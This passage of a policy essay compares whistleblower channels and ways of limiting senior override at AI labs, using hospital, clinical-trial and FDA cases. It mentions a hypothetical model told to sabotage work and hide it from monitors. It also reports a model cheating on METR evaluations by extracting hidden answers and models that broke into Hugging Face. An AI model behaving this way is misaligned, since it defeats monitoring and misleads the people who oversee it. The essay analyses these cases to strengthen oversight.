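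SB 53 also requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, the company must tell whoever filed a report how its investigation is going and what action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. At Chester, a rule like this would have put the doctors' concerns before the board in their own words, unless someone rewrote them first.

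The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for the most powerful models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with an AI provider can use it to report suspected breaches anonymously, and the office can send them questions and updates through a secure inbox. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's ban on retaliation against whistleblowers has covered reports of AI Act breaches. The ban protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also covers some public disclosures, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. An engineer in San Francisco could also send a report, but European law may not help much if an American employer fires that engineer.

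The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it was still in committee at the start of 2026. The bill would protect contractors as well as employees, and would stop companies from using employment contracts to remove that protection. Most importantly, it would protect people who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law.

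### A serious concern that breaks no law

Suppose a researcher at a lab in California is testing the monitors that will watch a new model after release. She instructs the model to sabotage a task and hide the sabotage, and the monitors miss 30 of 100 attempts. The chief executive reads her result, accepts the remaining risk and keeps the launch date, which is ten days away. The lab's framework requires "effective monitoring" but sets no minimum detection rate.

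The chief executive has probably not violated the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the companies' commitments were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains unclear.

She could rely instead on the provision about catastrophic danger. Suppose she estimates a 1% chance that missed sabotage will lead to an accident that kills 1,000 people. That is an average of 10 deaths, which most people would call serious. But a company lawyer could argue that a 1% chance of an accident nobody can describe in detail isn't a "specific and substantial danger". She might win, because she needs only reasonable cause for her belief, but her job would depend on how a judge interprets "specific and substantial".

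The anonymous channel may not hide her identity. If four people ran the test, an executive who reads the report has a one-in-four chance of guessing who wrote it, and a better chance if they remember who objected at the last meeting. The lab could also release the model before her first monthly update is due.

The Attorney General could ask the company questions, but would find it hard to penalise a company that had broken no rule. The AI Office can evaluate a model and then demand safeguards if it finds a serious systemic risk, even without a breach, but probably not in ten days. A journalist could publish within hours, but SB 53 would not protect the whistleblower for that disclosure, and the lab could fire her for revealing confidential test results.

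If she worked at OpenAI, her best hope would be the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because she would not have to prove that anyone had broken a rule. But SB 53 might not protect her if she contacted the committee directly. The committee's members are directors of the nonprofit, and a court would have to decide whether they count as people "with authority over" an employee of the company.

### Comparing the channels

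A whistleblowing channel is more useful if the recipient can act independently of the accused executive and the whistleblower learns the result. Every row in the table, except the one on hospital guardians, is for a report about a chief executive's decision to release a model.

| Channel | Who receives the report? | Can they act without the accused executive? | Does the reporter learn the result? |
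|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | The reporter's superior | Rarely | Usually, but informally |
| Freedom to Speak Up guardian | A hospital employee | Can go to the board, but can't order anything | Usually |
| Internal channel under SB 53 | People the company chooses; directors each quarter | Directors can | Yes, through monthly updates |
| OpenAI's SSC | Directors of the nonprofit | Yes, it can halt a release | No stated right |
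| California Attorney General | State lawyers | Yes, mainly if the company broke a law or an agreement | No guarantee |
| EU AI Office | A regulator | Yes, within the AI Act | Possibly, through the secure inbox |
| SEC | A regulator | Yes, within securities law | Often not |
| Press | A journalist | Can publish, but can't stop a release | Yes, if the story appears |

The internal channel under SB 53 is the best at keeping the person who raised the concern informed, while OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the most direct power over a launch. The two should connect, because the SSC's chair receives whatever the company regularly sends its directors, which ought to include the quarterly reports. But a model can be released before the next quarterly report is due. A warning about GPT-6 Astra that waited for that report could easily have reached the committee after the model was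 on sale.

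## How far does evidence from hospitals apply to AI labs?

The doctors at Chester took their warning to executives who controlled how the hospital would respond. A researcher who objects to a release at an AI lab is in much the same position. But most of the experiments on speaking up took place in simulated operating rooms and delivery rooms, where people had to challenge a surgeon or another senior doctor rather than an executive.

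### Surgeons, managers and chief executives

A surgeon can overrule a nurse during an operation but doesn't usually employ the nurse or write the hospital's rules, and the surgeon's superiors can step in afterwards. The chief executive of an AI lab has continuing power over the reviewers, and can set the launch date, choose who assesses the model and change the standard it has to meet. Some chief executives also own part of the company, as Anthropic's founders do, so a delay can cost them money.

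Hospital managers who dismissed clinicians' warnings are often a closer match because, like lab executives, they controlled what happened next. The doctors at Chester could not prove that they were right, and an evaluator with a few strange test results usually can't either. The lab's position is worse in one respect, because a chief executive usually wants the release that the reviewers are asking to stop, whereas the Chester executives had not planned what the doctors were complaining about.

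The hospital evidence most relevant to AI labs is about executives, and it is also the weakest. Researchers can randomly assign students to an encouraging or a discouraging surgeon, but they can't randomly assign hospitals to good or bad chief executives. Most of what we know about managers comes from inquiries into disasters.

Lab researchers may also have more bargaining power than junior hospital staff. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI companies could learn from industrial disasters, points out that employers compete fiercely for AI developers. Leading experts can move if a company seems unserious about safety. A researcher with other job offers has less to fear from an angry boss than a trainee obstetrician who needs a reference, although a large equity stake can keep researchers quiet.

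### When has a lab "skipped" a check?

It is fairly easy to tell whether a surgical team has skipped a check, even if people can disagree about whether the check was necessary. Researchers at a Swiss hospital watched 72 time-outs for *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, each with the same 21 items, and found that teams read the whole list in 87% of them. In Copenhagen, Møller and colleagues counted a time-out only if it took place between the start of the anaesthetic and the first cut.

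An AI lab's tests are harder to interpret than a hospital's. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

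Suppose a lab's rules required extra safeguards for models above 100 hours. This model would need them under only one of these three figures. A chief executive could avoid them by choosing the lowest figure, which follows METR's standard method. METR considered none of the three robust. It relied on other test results and the long-term trend when it judged that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

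The wording of a threshold can be just as uncertain. Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*) asked critics whether the models that broke into Hugging Face had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought they had, on a plain reading. But he conceded that the threshold requires attacks on unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this case might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question.

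The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February also depended on wording. OpenAI had cautiously treated the model as High for cybersecurity without "definitive evidence" that it had reached that level. But the company said its framework didn't require the disputed safeguards, because the model had not been shown capable of working alone for long periods. Johnson pointed out in July that the models in the Hugging Face attack had reportedly worked alone for days, so OpenAI could hardly give the same answer again.

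An accusation that a leader skipped a safety process is strongest when it concerns a step in the procedure. Microsoft, for example, could check its records to settle whether the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had reviewed the Indian test of GPT-4. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is often a matter of judgment, and a leader who disagrees with the reviewers about it has overruled them but hasn't skipped anything. However, a leader who simply wants to launch can also claim to disagree honestly.

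Better tests may not remove the ambiguity soon. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy in February, it said capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

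Time also makes the temptation greater at a lab. *Impact of surgical checklists on the time of surgical processes* cites an American study of 7,265 orthopaedic operations in which the checklist made no significant difference to time in the operating room. By contrast, the European Union's code of practice regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious AI risks. Outside evaluators have often had much less, according to a list by the blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. It gives three working days for Britain's AI Security Institute to test Claude Opus 4.6, and about three weeks for METR to test GPT-5. (An AI model did the research for the list and its human author only spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong.)

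A surgeon who skips the time-out saves perhaps a minute, so the motive is more likely to be impatience or habit than schedule pressure. An executive who cuts a four-week evaluation to one week gains three weeks on a competitor. Showing that a check is quick may persuade a surgeon, but that argument doesn't apply to a lab's serious checks, which take much longer.

### Counting the disasters

Hospitals can sometimes measure whether a safety practice reduces harm because they treat so many patients. Suppose a practice cuts the rate of harmful outcomes from 5% to 2.5%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect (5% significance). *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

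n = [1.960 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.05 and 0.025, and p̄ is their average, 0.0375. The value 1.960 comes from the chosen significance level, and 0.842 comes from the chosen power. The two terms in the square brackets are 0.527 and 0.226, and they add up to about 0.752. Squaring that gives 0.566, and dividing by 0.025², or 0.000625, gives about 906 cases in each group.

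The eight hospitals in the first checklist trial had about four times that many patients in each group. AI companies have far fewer cases to study. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's evaluations, which covered 11 models from three companies between March 2023 and April 2025. METR doesn't test every release, and releases have become more frequent. But even if the whole industry made one major release a week, it would take about 35 years to reach the 1,812 releases needed for both groups, and the last models would have little in common with the first.

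Catastrophes should also be much rarer than 5%. If a safety practice cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 releases to 1 in 2,000, the same formula would require about 47,000 releases in each group to detect the effect. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Kroll and colleagues point out that although problems prove a system has failed, their absence doesn't prove that it is safe. A lab that made 20 releases without a disaster could still have a true risk of up to about 14% per release, because at that risk 20 releases in a row would avoid disaster about one time in 20.

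Nobody should therefore expect a trial showing that a safety committee prevents AI catastrophes. Studying how people behave is much easier, because the effects can be large and every participant provides a result. In Salazar's experiment, 82% of students spoke up when the surgeon was encouraging and 30% when the surgeon was discouraging. By the same formula, a study would need about 14 people in each group to detect a difference that large. The formula is only approximate for such small groups, and the effect on experienced researchers could be smaller. But a lab could test 100 of its staff in a simulated launch meeting and learn how its own people behave, which no hospital study could show.

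### Would borrowed practices become rituals?

Some people who work on AI safety doubt that most practices from medicine would transfer to AI labs. Surgeons know roughly what can go wrong in a common operation, so they can write a useful checklist. AI researchers often don't know what a new model might do, and can't safely rehearse the worst outcomes. If a lab adopts a burdensome procedure that doesn't fit its work, staff will learn to follow it without taking it seriously. Exceptions will then become routine, and the lab's paperwork will make it look safe when it isn't.

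Medicine's history supports part of this objection, because hospitals borrowed many of their methods too. *The Moment of Patient Safety*, a history of patient safety in Britain's health service, describes how confidential reporting, pre-flight checklists and simulation training in aviation inspired efforts to make hospitals safer. *Safety in Healthcare* cites a meta-analysis in which training based on the methods of airline crews improved teamwork among health care staff. Yet Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, wrote that no hospital or health system had achieved consistent excellence throughout. An AI lab that copied hospitals would therefore be copying organisations that were still trying to become as reliable as airlines.

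Other safety methods brought into health care from hazardous industries fitted badly. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) applied one such method, a ranking of safety measures, to 42 measures that teams at four British hospitals had planned. The ranking favours replacing dangerous equipment over changing what people do. It put 35 of the 42 in a "weak" category, which lumped together training, clearer roles, better handovers and a trolley of equipment for treating sepsis.

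Liberati and colleagues thought the ranking was at fault. In their view, a measure's success depends on how well it fits the hazard and on whether managers and influential clinicians support it. They warned that merely duplicating ideas from other fields could be "ineffective, if not harmful". Their study classified the measures without testing whether they worked, so it can't show how many of the 35 deserved the label. But their warning is a good reason not to give a lab a surgical checklist with only the terminology changed.

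The objection is much weaker against findings about how people behave under authority. Milgram's volunteers weren't treating patients, and the term "authority gradient" was used in aviation before hospitals adopted it. People defer to someone in charge in these very different settings, so AI researchers probably do too. Knowing more about the model than the chief executive does might give them confidence, but most of the anaesthetists in Raemer's trial didn't challenge a colleague, even though they were fully qualified.

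Hospitals also provide some of the best evidence, including the Copenhagen checklist records, that safety practices can become symbolic. The same could happen at a lab that appoints an official critic to argue against every launch. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect if the dissent wasn't authentic or the others saw it as a formality.

### Culture can't be installed

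In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that good scores on measures of model performance, such as AUC (area under the curve), don't make a system safe, because accidents also depend on deadlines, incentives and who has the power to decide. They also warn against treating "safety culture" as one more component to add. Borrowing a comparison from the sociologist Susan Silbey, they write that engineers often think of culture as if it were an operating system to install.

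In their account, a good culture makes it acceptable for junior staff to object, but it doesn't determine whether the organisation acts on the objection. The objection succeeds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger disaster. Otherwise, staff have to win that argument again each time, usually with a launch date approaching. In 1986, engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch.

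Software companies have a partial answer in site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. A company sets an "error budget", a limit on how much failure it will tolerate, and delaying new features becomes acceptable once a service exceeds that limit. Leaders often keep the power to launch anyway, but engineers deliberately make this difficult and expect a review afterwards. These companies resemble AI labs more than hospitals do. But the approach works partly because an outage costs the company money and anyone can measure how long it lasted. A lab can't keep an error budget for catastrophes. Kroll and colleagues think that outside forces such as regulation must bind a company where safety conflicts with its interests.

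Their argument has limits. They draw mainly on organisations that had disasters, but many companies with rushed staff and optimistic managers never have one. They also reject the focus on hypothetical future AI disasters, which most of the labs' safety frameworks address. But their warning about culture doesn't depend on that view, and medicine has reached a similar conclusion. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care quality, describes high reliability as a frame of mind, "not a specific structure".

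Outside auditors could look for that frame of mind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that they judge whether a lab searches for hidden faults, as well as whether it has the right policies. Auditors would need to see how the lab handled real objections, because a company can prepare for questions about its culture as easily as it can write a policy.

### Which findings transfer?

| Finding from health care | Does it transfer? | Reason |
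|---|---|---|
| Junior people often stay silent or only hint at a danger | Well | It appears in many settings, including some outside medicine |
| People object more when the leader invites it | Well, but the size of the effect may differ | It concerns the relationship with the leader more than the task |
| Managers can ignore warnings that reach them | Well | Lab executives have similar control over the response |
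| Records can show checks that nobody did properly | Well | Staff at labs also have reasons to make a process look complete |
| Exceptions become routine | In part | Major releases are rare and differ from one another, but staff run tests and handle alerts every day |
| Staff can stop unsafe work if leaders back them | In part | A nurse can point to a missed step, while a reviewer may have only a disputed result |
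| Specialists from outside the team challenge seniors more easily | In part | Most of a lab's reviewers still work for the same chief executive |
| A checklist reduces deaths by a certain percentage | No | The figure depends on the operations, the patients and the hospital |
| A safety check costs almost no time | No | Serious evaluations of a model can take weeks |
| A fixed list covers the main dangers | No | New models can be dangerous in ways that nobody has listed |

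## Which designs in medicine have resisted senior override?

Encouraging junior staff to object still leaves the decision with the person they are objecting to. Medicine also has arrangements that limit what a senior person can do after an objection, or at least make it hard to override the objection unnoticed. The strictest applies to research on people.

### Officials who can refuse but not approve

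Before most American universities and hospitals can do research on people, they need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks whether a study treats its subjects ethically. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, the institution's officials may refuse a study the board has approved but may not approve one the board has not approved. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has the same rule for the trials it oversees, in eCFR's *Review by institution*.

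A university president can therefore stop an approved study, but can't start a rejected one without persuading the board or getting the researchers to change their plans. A study also can't begin if the board simply doesn't act, because the rule requires its approval. Researchers can't get approval for a mild version and then run a harsher one, because the eCFR also requires the board to approve changes to an approved study, except those necessary to remove an immediate hazard to a subject.

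The main evidence that this design resists override is its wording, which leaves an official little room for argument. It is much harder to find out how often officials have wanted to revive a rejected study and given up.

Institutions and companies can get around the board. The institution normally appoints the board's members, and staff can classify some low-risk research as exempt from review. A company can also look for a more lenient board. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that it had sent a made-up study of a surgical gel to three commercial boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. If each board independently had a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous study, a company that could try up to three boards would have about a 49% chance of approval (1 − 0.8³).

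The drawback of the veto is that nobody at the institution can overrule a board that is too strict. A researcher whose good study is refused has to revise it or give up. But a mistaken refusal usually delays research rather than a patient's ordinary treatment, so it tends to do less immediate harm than it would on a hospital ward.

### Results that the company can't see

A drug trial can run for years, and early results may show that the drug is harmful. The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, could lose a lot of money if the trial stops. Many sponsors therefore appoint a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who review the results as they come in and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

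The data monitoring committee usually analyses unblinded data, according to FDA Law Blog, so it can compare the patients who got the drug with those who didn't. The people running the trial can't make that comparison. Clinical Leader (2024) reported that, under the FDA's draft guidance, a trial's steering committee should always stay blinded and should deal directly with the monitoring committee only in open sessions. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* explains that the monitoring committee keeps separate minutes of its closed sessions, which the FDA can ask for after the trial.

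Executives will find it hard to dispute figures they haven't seen, and they can't respond to a disappointing trend by quietly changing what the trial measures. The committee's strength comes from this control of information, since its formal power is weak. Its main responsibility is to make recommendations to the sponsor, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024). It can't formally stop a trial, just as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't formally stop a release.

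A sponsor that disagrees with a recommendation to stop a trial can continue, but the recommendation exists in writing. Hogan Lovells says the sponsor should also check whether the reason for the recommendation, such as an increase in serious and unexpected side effects, requires it to notify the FDA.

One such disagreement became public in March 2021, although it concerned publicity rather than stopping a trial. AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring board told the company and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a government body involved in the trial, that the announcement might be based on outdated data. The institute published the board's concern, and within days the company revised the figure to 76%. The company made this small change quickly because the board could report its concern to someone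 outside the company.

FDA regulations require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency research in which patients can't give consent, under a provision that Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) identifies. Sponsors of other trials can therefore avoid a committee's oversight by not appointing one. The FDA's broader advice, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is a nonbinding draft. Sponsors still have a reason to want a committee. FDA Law Blog points out that one able to weigh all the unblinded data may allow a trial to continue when the sponsor would otherwise have had to end it.

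Monitoring also creates a risk of stopping a trial for no good reason. If a committee tests a useless drug's results five times, each time accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Committees therefore usually agree beforehand to demand much stronger evidence at the early checks. Looking only at side effects can also mislead them, because a drug with serious side effects may still save more patients than it harms. King & Spalding say the FDA has put more emphasis on judging safety data alongside evidence that the drug works.

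### Warnings that doctors click past

A soft stop warns the user and lets them continue, while a hard stop blocks the action until they meet a condition. Most warnings in hospital prescribing software are soft stops. If a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly, a message appears, and the doctor can dismiss it and place the order anyway.

Clinicians ignore many of these warnings, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides are probably correct. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Brian Strom, a University of Pennsylvania researcher, said that very few of the millions of possible drug interactions had been proved to matter clinically. But a doctor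 who dismisses 20 pointless warnings a day can easily dismiss an important one too.

Strom's team tested a much harder stop on one dangerous combination. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen its effect enough to cause bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to either an alert that blocked the second drug or the usual system, in which a pharmacist intervened. The alert was "nearly" a hard stop because a clinician could still get the drug by taking extra steps, usually calling the pharmacy.

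The trial produced 342 alerts. Penn Medicine reported that clinicians gave up the order, meaning they did not place it again within ten minutes, after 57.2% of near-hard stops and 13.5% of the usual alerts. Because the trial was randomized, this is strong evidence that the near-hard stop changed what clinicians did. They still reordered the drug after 43% of near-hard stops.

The university's IRB ended the trial after six months because the new alert had delayed treatment for four patients, rare cases who could have benefited from getting the risky combination immediately. The alert "worked extremely well, but putting it in place actually hurt people," Strom told Fierce Healthcare (*How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*).

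Of the 342 alerts, 194 were near-hard stops. Clinicians gave up 111 orders after those 194 alerts, compared with about 26 if they had responded as they did to the usual system. The harder stop prevented about 85 more orders, but it delayed treatment for four patients. The trial can't show whether the benefit outweighed the harm, because it measured prescribing and not bleeding. Assuming a bleed and a delay are equally harmful, the stop prevented as much harm as it caused if about one in 21 of those 85 orders would have caused a bleed.

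Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", when there is no alternative. His example was blocking orders of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for pregnant women. That rule has hardly any legitimate exceptions.

### A hospital where anyone can stop the line

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle requires every employee who sees a danger to a patient to halt the work and report it, and each alert leads to an investigation, according to *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009). The idea came from car factories, where a worker who spots a defect can stop the production line. The rule goes further than the one for Michigan's intensive care nurses, who had permission to stop a doctor, because a Virginia Mason nurse who keeps quiet about a danger is breaking it.

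Some of the hospital's leaders feared that "we would never get the line started again," as Cathie Furman, a senior vice president, put it in Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*. Gary Kaplan, the chief executive, insisted on the system anyway. He also decided that an executive, not a supervisor or manager, would respond to each call, and asked his executives to commit to dropping whatever they were doing when one came.

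The alert works against a senior surgeon because an executive, rather than the surgeon, decides whether to resume. The executive has more power than the surgeon and is in no hurry to finish the operation. The alert doesn't work against the executives themselves, who can hear it and restart the work, so the Seattle nurse depends on Kaplan and his colleagues wanting to be interrupted.

Staff had filed 50,000 alerts by September 2014, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. At the end of that year they averaged 879 a month, and the hospital was aiming for 1,000. An increase more likely means that staff were reporting more of what they saw than that the hospital was becoming more dangerous, since they can also file alerts about harm that hasn't happened yet.

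It is much less clear how many patients the system has saved. Virginia Mason Institute's *Is It Possible to Fix Broken Systems and Processes?* credits the alerts with a large improvement, but the institute belongs to the hospital and teaches its methods to others. The comparison is also only with the hospital's own past, not with a similar hospital that had no alerts. Kaplan was reorganising much of the hospital's other work at the same time, and medicine was improving everywhere.

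Staff also can't raise an alert about a danger they don't notice. In 2004, when the system was already running, staff mistook an antiseptic for the dye they needed for a scan because the two liquids looked alike. They injected it into a patient named Mary McClinton, and she died.

The main drawback is the demand on senior people's time. An average of 879 alerts a month is about 29 a day, which would take 29 hours of executive time daily if each alert took an hour. Most alerts surely take less, but a chief executive could still find this wasteful and hand the job to middle managers, who would find it harder to say no to a surgeon.

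### Overruling the reviewers in writing

Senior officials at the FDA can overrule the agency's reviewers, but they must explain why. Under the U.S. Code (2020), after the agency approves a new drug, it must publish its reviews, including any disagreements, and managers may not alter a finished review.

In 2016 the FDA was considering eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and usually die between their teens and their thirties. No drug for the disease had FDA approval. Eteplirsen's maker, Sarepta, wanted accelerated approval, which the FDA can give if a drug's effect on a laboratory measure is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then confirm the benefit in further trials.

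In the best-controlled data, from 12 patients, dystrophin rose on average by only 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level. *Agency Scientific Dispute* (Unger, 2016) reports that the review team unanimously opposed approval. Ellis Unger, who ran the office that would usually have made the decision, agreed with the team. A committee of outside advisers had voted 7–6 against accelerated approval before the 12-patient data arrived. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve the drug anyway.

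Woodcock had serious reasons to approve the drug. Nobody knew the minimum amount of dystrophin that would help, and she thought even a small increase could help a boy keep walking for longer. The disease was fatal, there was no alternative, and the drug seemed fairly safe. She had told the advisers that refusing a drug that works is also a mistake, and that patients suffer most of the consequences. But she also told the agency's dispute board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because without an approval it would run out of money to study this drug and similar ones.

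Unger appealed. Luciana Borio, then the FDA's acting chief scientist, chaired the board that heard the appeal and reported its findings in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016). The board could judge only whether Woodcock had considered the evidence and listened to Unger, not whether she was right. It found she had done both. But before she had seen even the team's draft reviews, she had told the team that she intended to approve the drug, and the board feared that this had "chilled scientific debate".

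One reviewer told the board that they were very familiar with the research Woodcock relied on and could have contributed a lot to her analysis, but hadn't tried because her mind seemed made up. Nurses and trainees give the same reason for keeping quiet. A rule that protects reviewers' written opinions doesn't help much if reviewers stop offering them. The reviewer also said that at least two members of the team had left the FDA or were leaving, after the internal dispute and heavy outside pressure.

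Borio personally thought the data too weak for approval, and the board urged the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, to have the science reviewed. Califf concluded that Woodcock had not given in to pressure, BioPharma Dive reported, and he deferred to her. He said he lacked the technical expertise, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. He also thought a political appointee should not be "delving into individual product decisions", as BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016) quotes him. That is a decent principle, since politicians could do a lot of damage by choosing drugs. But deferring to Woodcock meant that the only formal judgment on Unger's scientific objection came from the person he was objecting to.

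Woodcock had relied partly on further trials to settle the matter, which were slow. When Sarepta appealed against the rejection of golodirsen, a related drug, the official who granted the appeal pointed out that the company had failed to run eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* describes how Unger had resisted golodirsen too. In 2024, nearly eight years after eteplirsen's approval, its confirmatory trial was still unfinished.

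### What happened with Elevidys

Elevidys, also a Sarepta treatment for Duchenne, is a gene therapy. In 2023 FDA reviewers again recommended against approval, but this time the outside advisers voted 8–6 in favour. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, gave it accelerated approval for boys aged four and five who could walk.

In his 2023 *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Marks agreed with the reviewers that the trial as a whole had not shown a benefit. But treated boys aged four and five had gained 4.3 points on a movement scale, compared with 1.9 points for boys on placebo. Only eight boys of that age were treated, and the researchers had not planned to test that age group separately. Marks accepted the uncertainty because muscle damage is irreversible and some boys might miss their chance while waiting for better evidence. He also refused to include older boys,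 since an ineffective gene therapy could leave them unable to receive a better one later.

A trial with 125 boys then missed its main goal. Treated boys did 0.65 points better than boys on placebo on the same scale, a difference that could easily have been chance (p = 0.24). Three review teams and two top officials advised rejecting a wider approval, BioPharma Dive reported. Marks overruled them in June 2024. His second *Center Director Decisional Memo* relies on other measures from the trial, which he found "compelling". For example, treated boys cut the time they took to stand up from the floor by 0.64 seconds more than boys on placebo did.

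Marks extended the approval to all patients aged four or over who could walk, except those with certain mutations. He also gave accelerated approval for patients who could not walk, for whom there was much less direct evidence. Only eight of them had received the therapy in the study he cited, which had no placebo group. Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of the approval, pointed out that the FDA's own clinical review recorded that he was approving the application "by overriding" the agency's reviewers.

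In June 2025 the FDA (2025) announced that two boys who could not walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving the therapy Elevidys. The next month it asked Sarepta to stop distributing Elevidys. In November it added its most prominent safety warning and limited the therapy to patients who can walk.

The reviewers objected that Elevidys had not been shown to work, and Marks wrote that he agreed with their conclusions about safety, so the deaths don't prove that the reviewers had foreseen the danger. Still, if he had followed their advice, boys who could not walk would probably have received the therapy only in trials. The rest of his decision, approval for older boys who can walk, still stands.

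Unger thought eteplirsen might be the first time the head of an FDA centre had overruled both a review team and an advisory committee on whether a drug worked. According to CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency*, he feared this would set a precedent for approving drugs for rare diseases on a director's opinion alone. By 2024, senior officials had sided with Sarepta against the reviewers on four Duchenne decisions. This looks like the normalisation of deviance, but some of the change was policy, because Congress had also told the FDA to be flexible about serious diseases.

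Writing down the reasons did not prevent any of these overrides, but it let outsiders see who had objected, how the official had answered and which promises to check later. The public has no comparable record for GPT-4 Turbo.

### How hard should a stop be?

Making a stop harder prevents bad overrides and good ones alike. Let p be the share of stops that are right, H the harm that a right stop prevents and C the harm that a wrong stop causes. Suppose that, under a soft stop, senior people override a share a of the right stops and a share b of the wrong ones. Making the stop hard is worthwhile if

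p × a × H > (1 − p) × b × C

The left side is the harm from bad overrides, which a hard stop would prevent. The right side is the harm that good overrides now avoid, which a hard stop would bring back. The table uses invented numbers for 100 stops. In this example, senior people have fairly good judgment, overriding 80% of the wrong stops and 50% of the right ones, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

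| Stops that are right | Bad overrides prevented | Good overrides prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.5 | 4 | Hard stop |
| 60% | 30 | 32 | Nearly equal |
| 10% | 5 | 72 | Soft stop |

The rule against isotretinoin in pregnancy belongs in the top row, and most drug interaction alerts in the bottom one. The harm from a wrong stop matters just as much. If a wrong stop did ten times as much harm as a right one prevented, the rule would have to be right about 94% of the time to justify a hard stop, instead of about 62%. Woodcock made a similar argument about eteplirsen, that boys refused a drug that worked would lose abilities they could never regain. Ethics boards can have a hard veto partly because a wrongly rejected study can usually be revised.

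People who want to override a rule tend to believe it is wrong, so they shouldn't be the only judges of it. In Philadelphia, the clinicians who found the near-hard stop inconvenient could not switch it off, but the IRB could, and did so after four patients had been affected.

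## Which designs could bind an AI lab's leadership?

Unlike the clinicians in Philadelphia, the chief executive of an AI lab can usually waive a safety check or appoint the people who decide whether to waive it. A lab could give up some of that power, and outsiders could add checks that its leaders don't control.

### A committee that leaders can't overrule

A lab could give a release committee the one-way veto that ethics boards have over research on people, so that leaders could not release a model without the committee's approval. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may already have a similar power, but its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only advise.

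By itself, a review committee's veto blocks only the simplest override, in which the chief executive rejects the committee's advice. A chief executive who expects a refusal could still call the model a minor update that needs no approval, change the rule, or wait for a member's term to end and appoint someone friendlier. The veto is much stronger if the committee decides which models need its approval, if a weaker rule can't apply to a model already under review, and if someone other than the chief executive chooses the members.

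The committee's approval should also cover only the deployment it reviewed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) ties each safety case to deploying a system "in a given way". If the committee approved a chatbot for 500 testers, the lab would need new approval to give the same model internet access and offer it to everyone.

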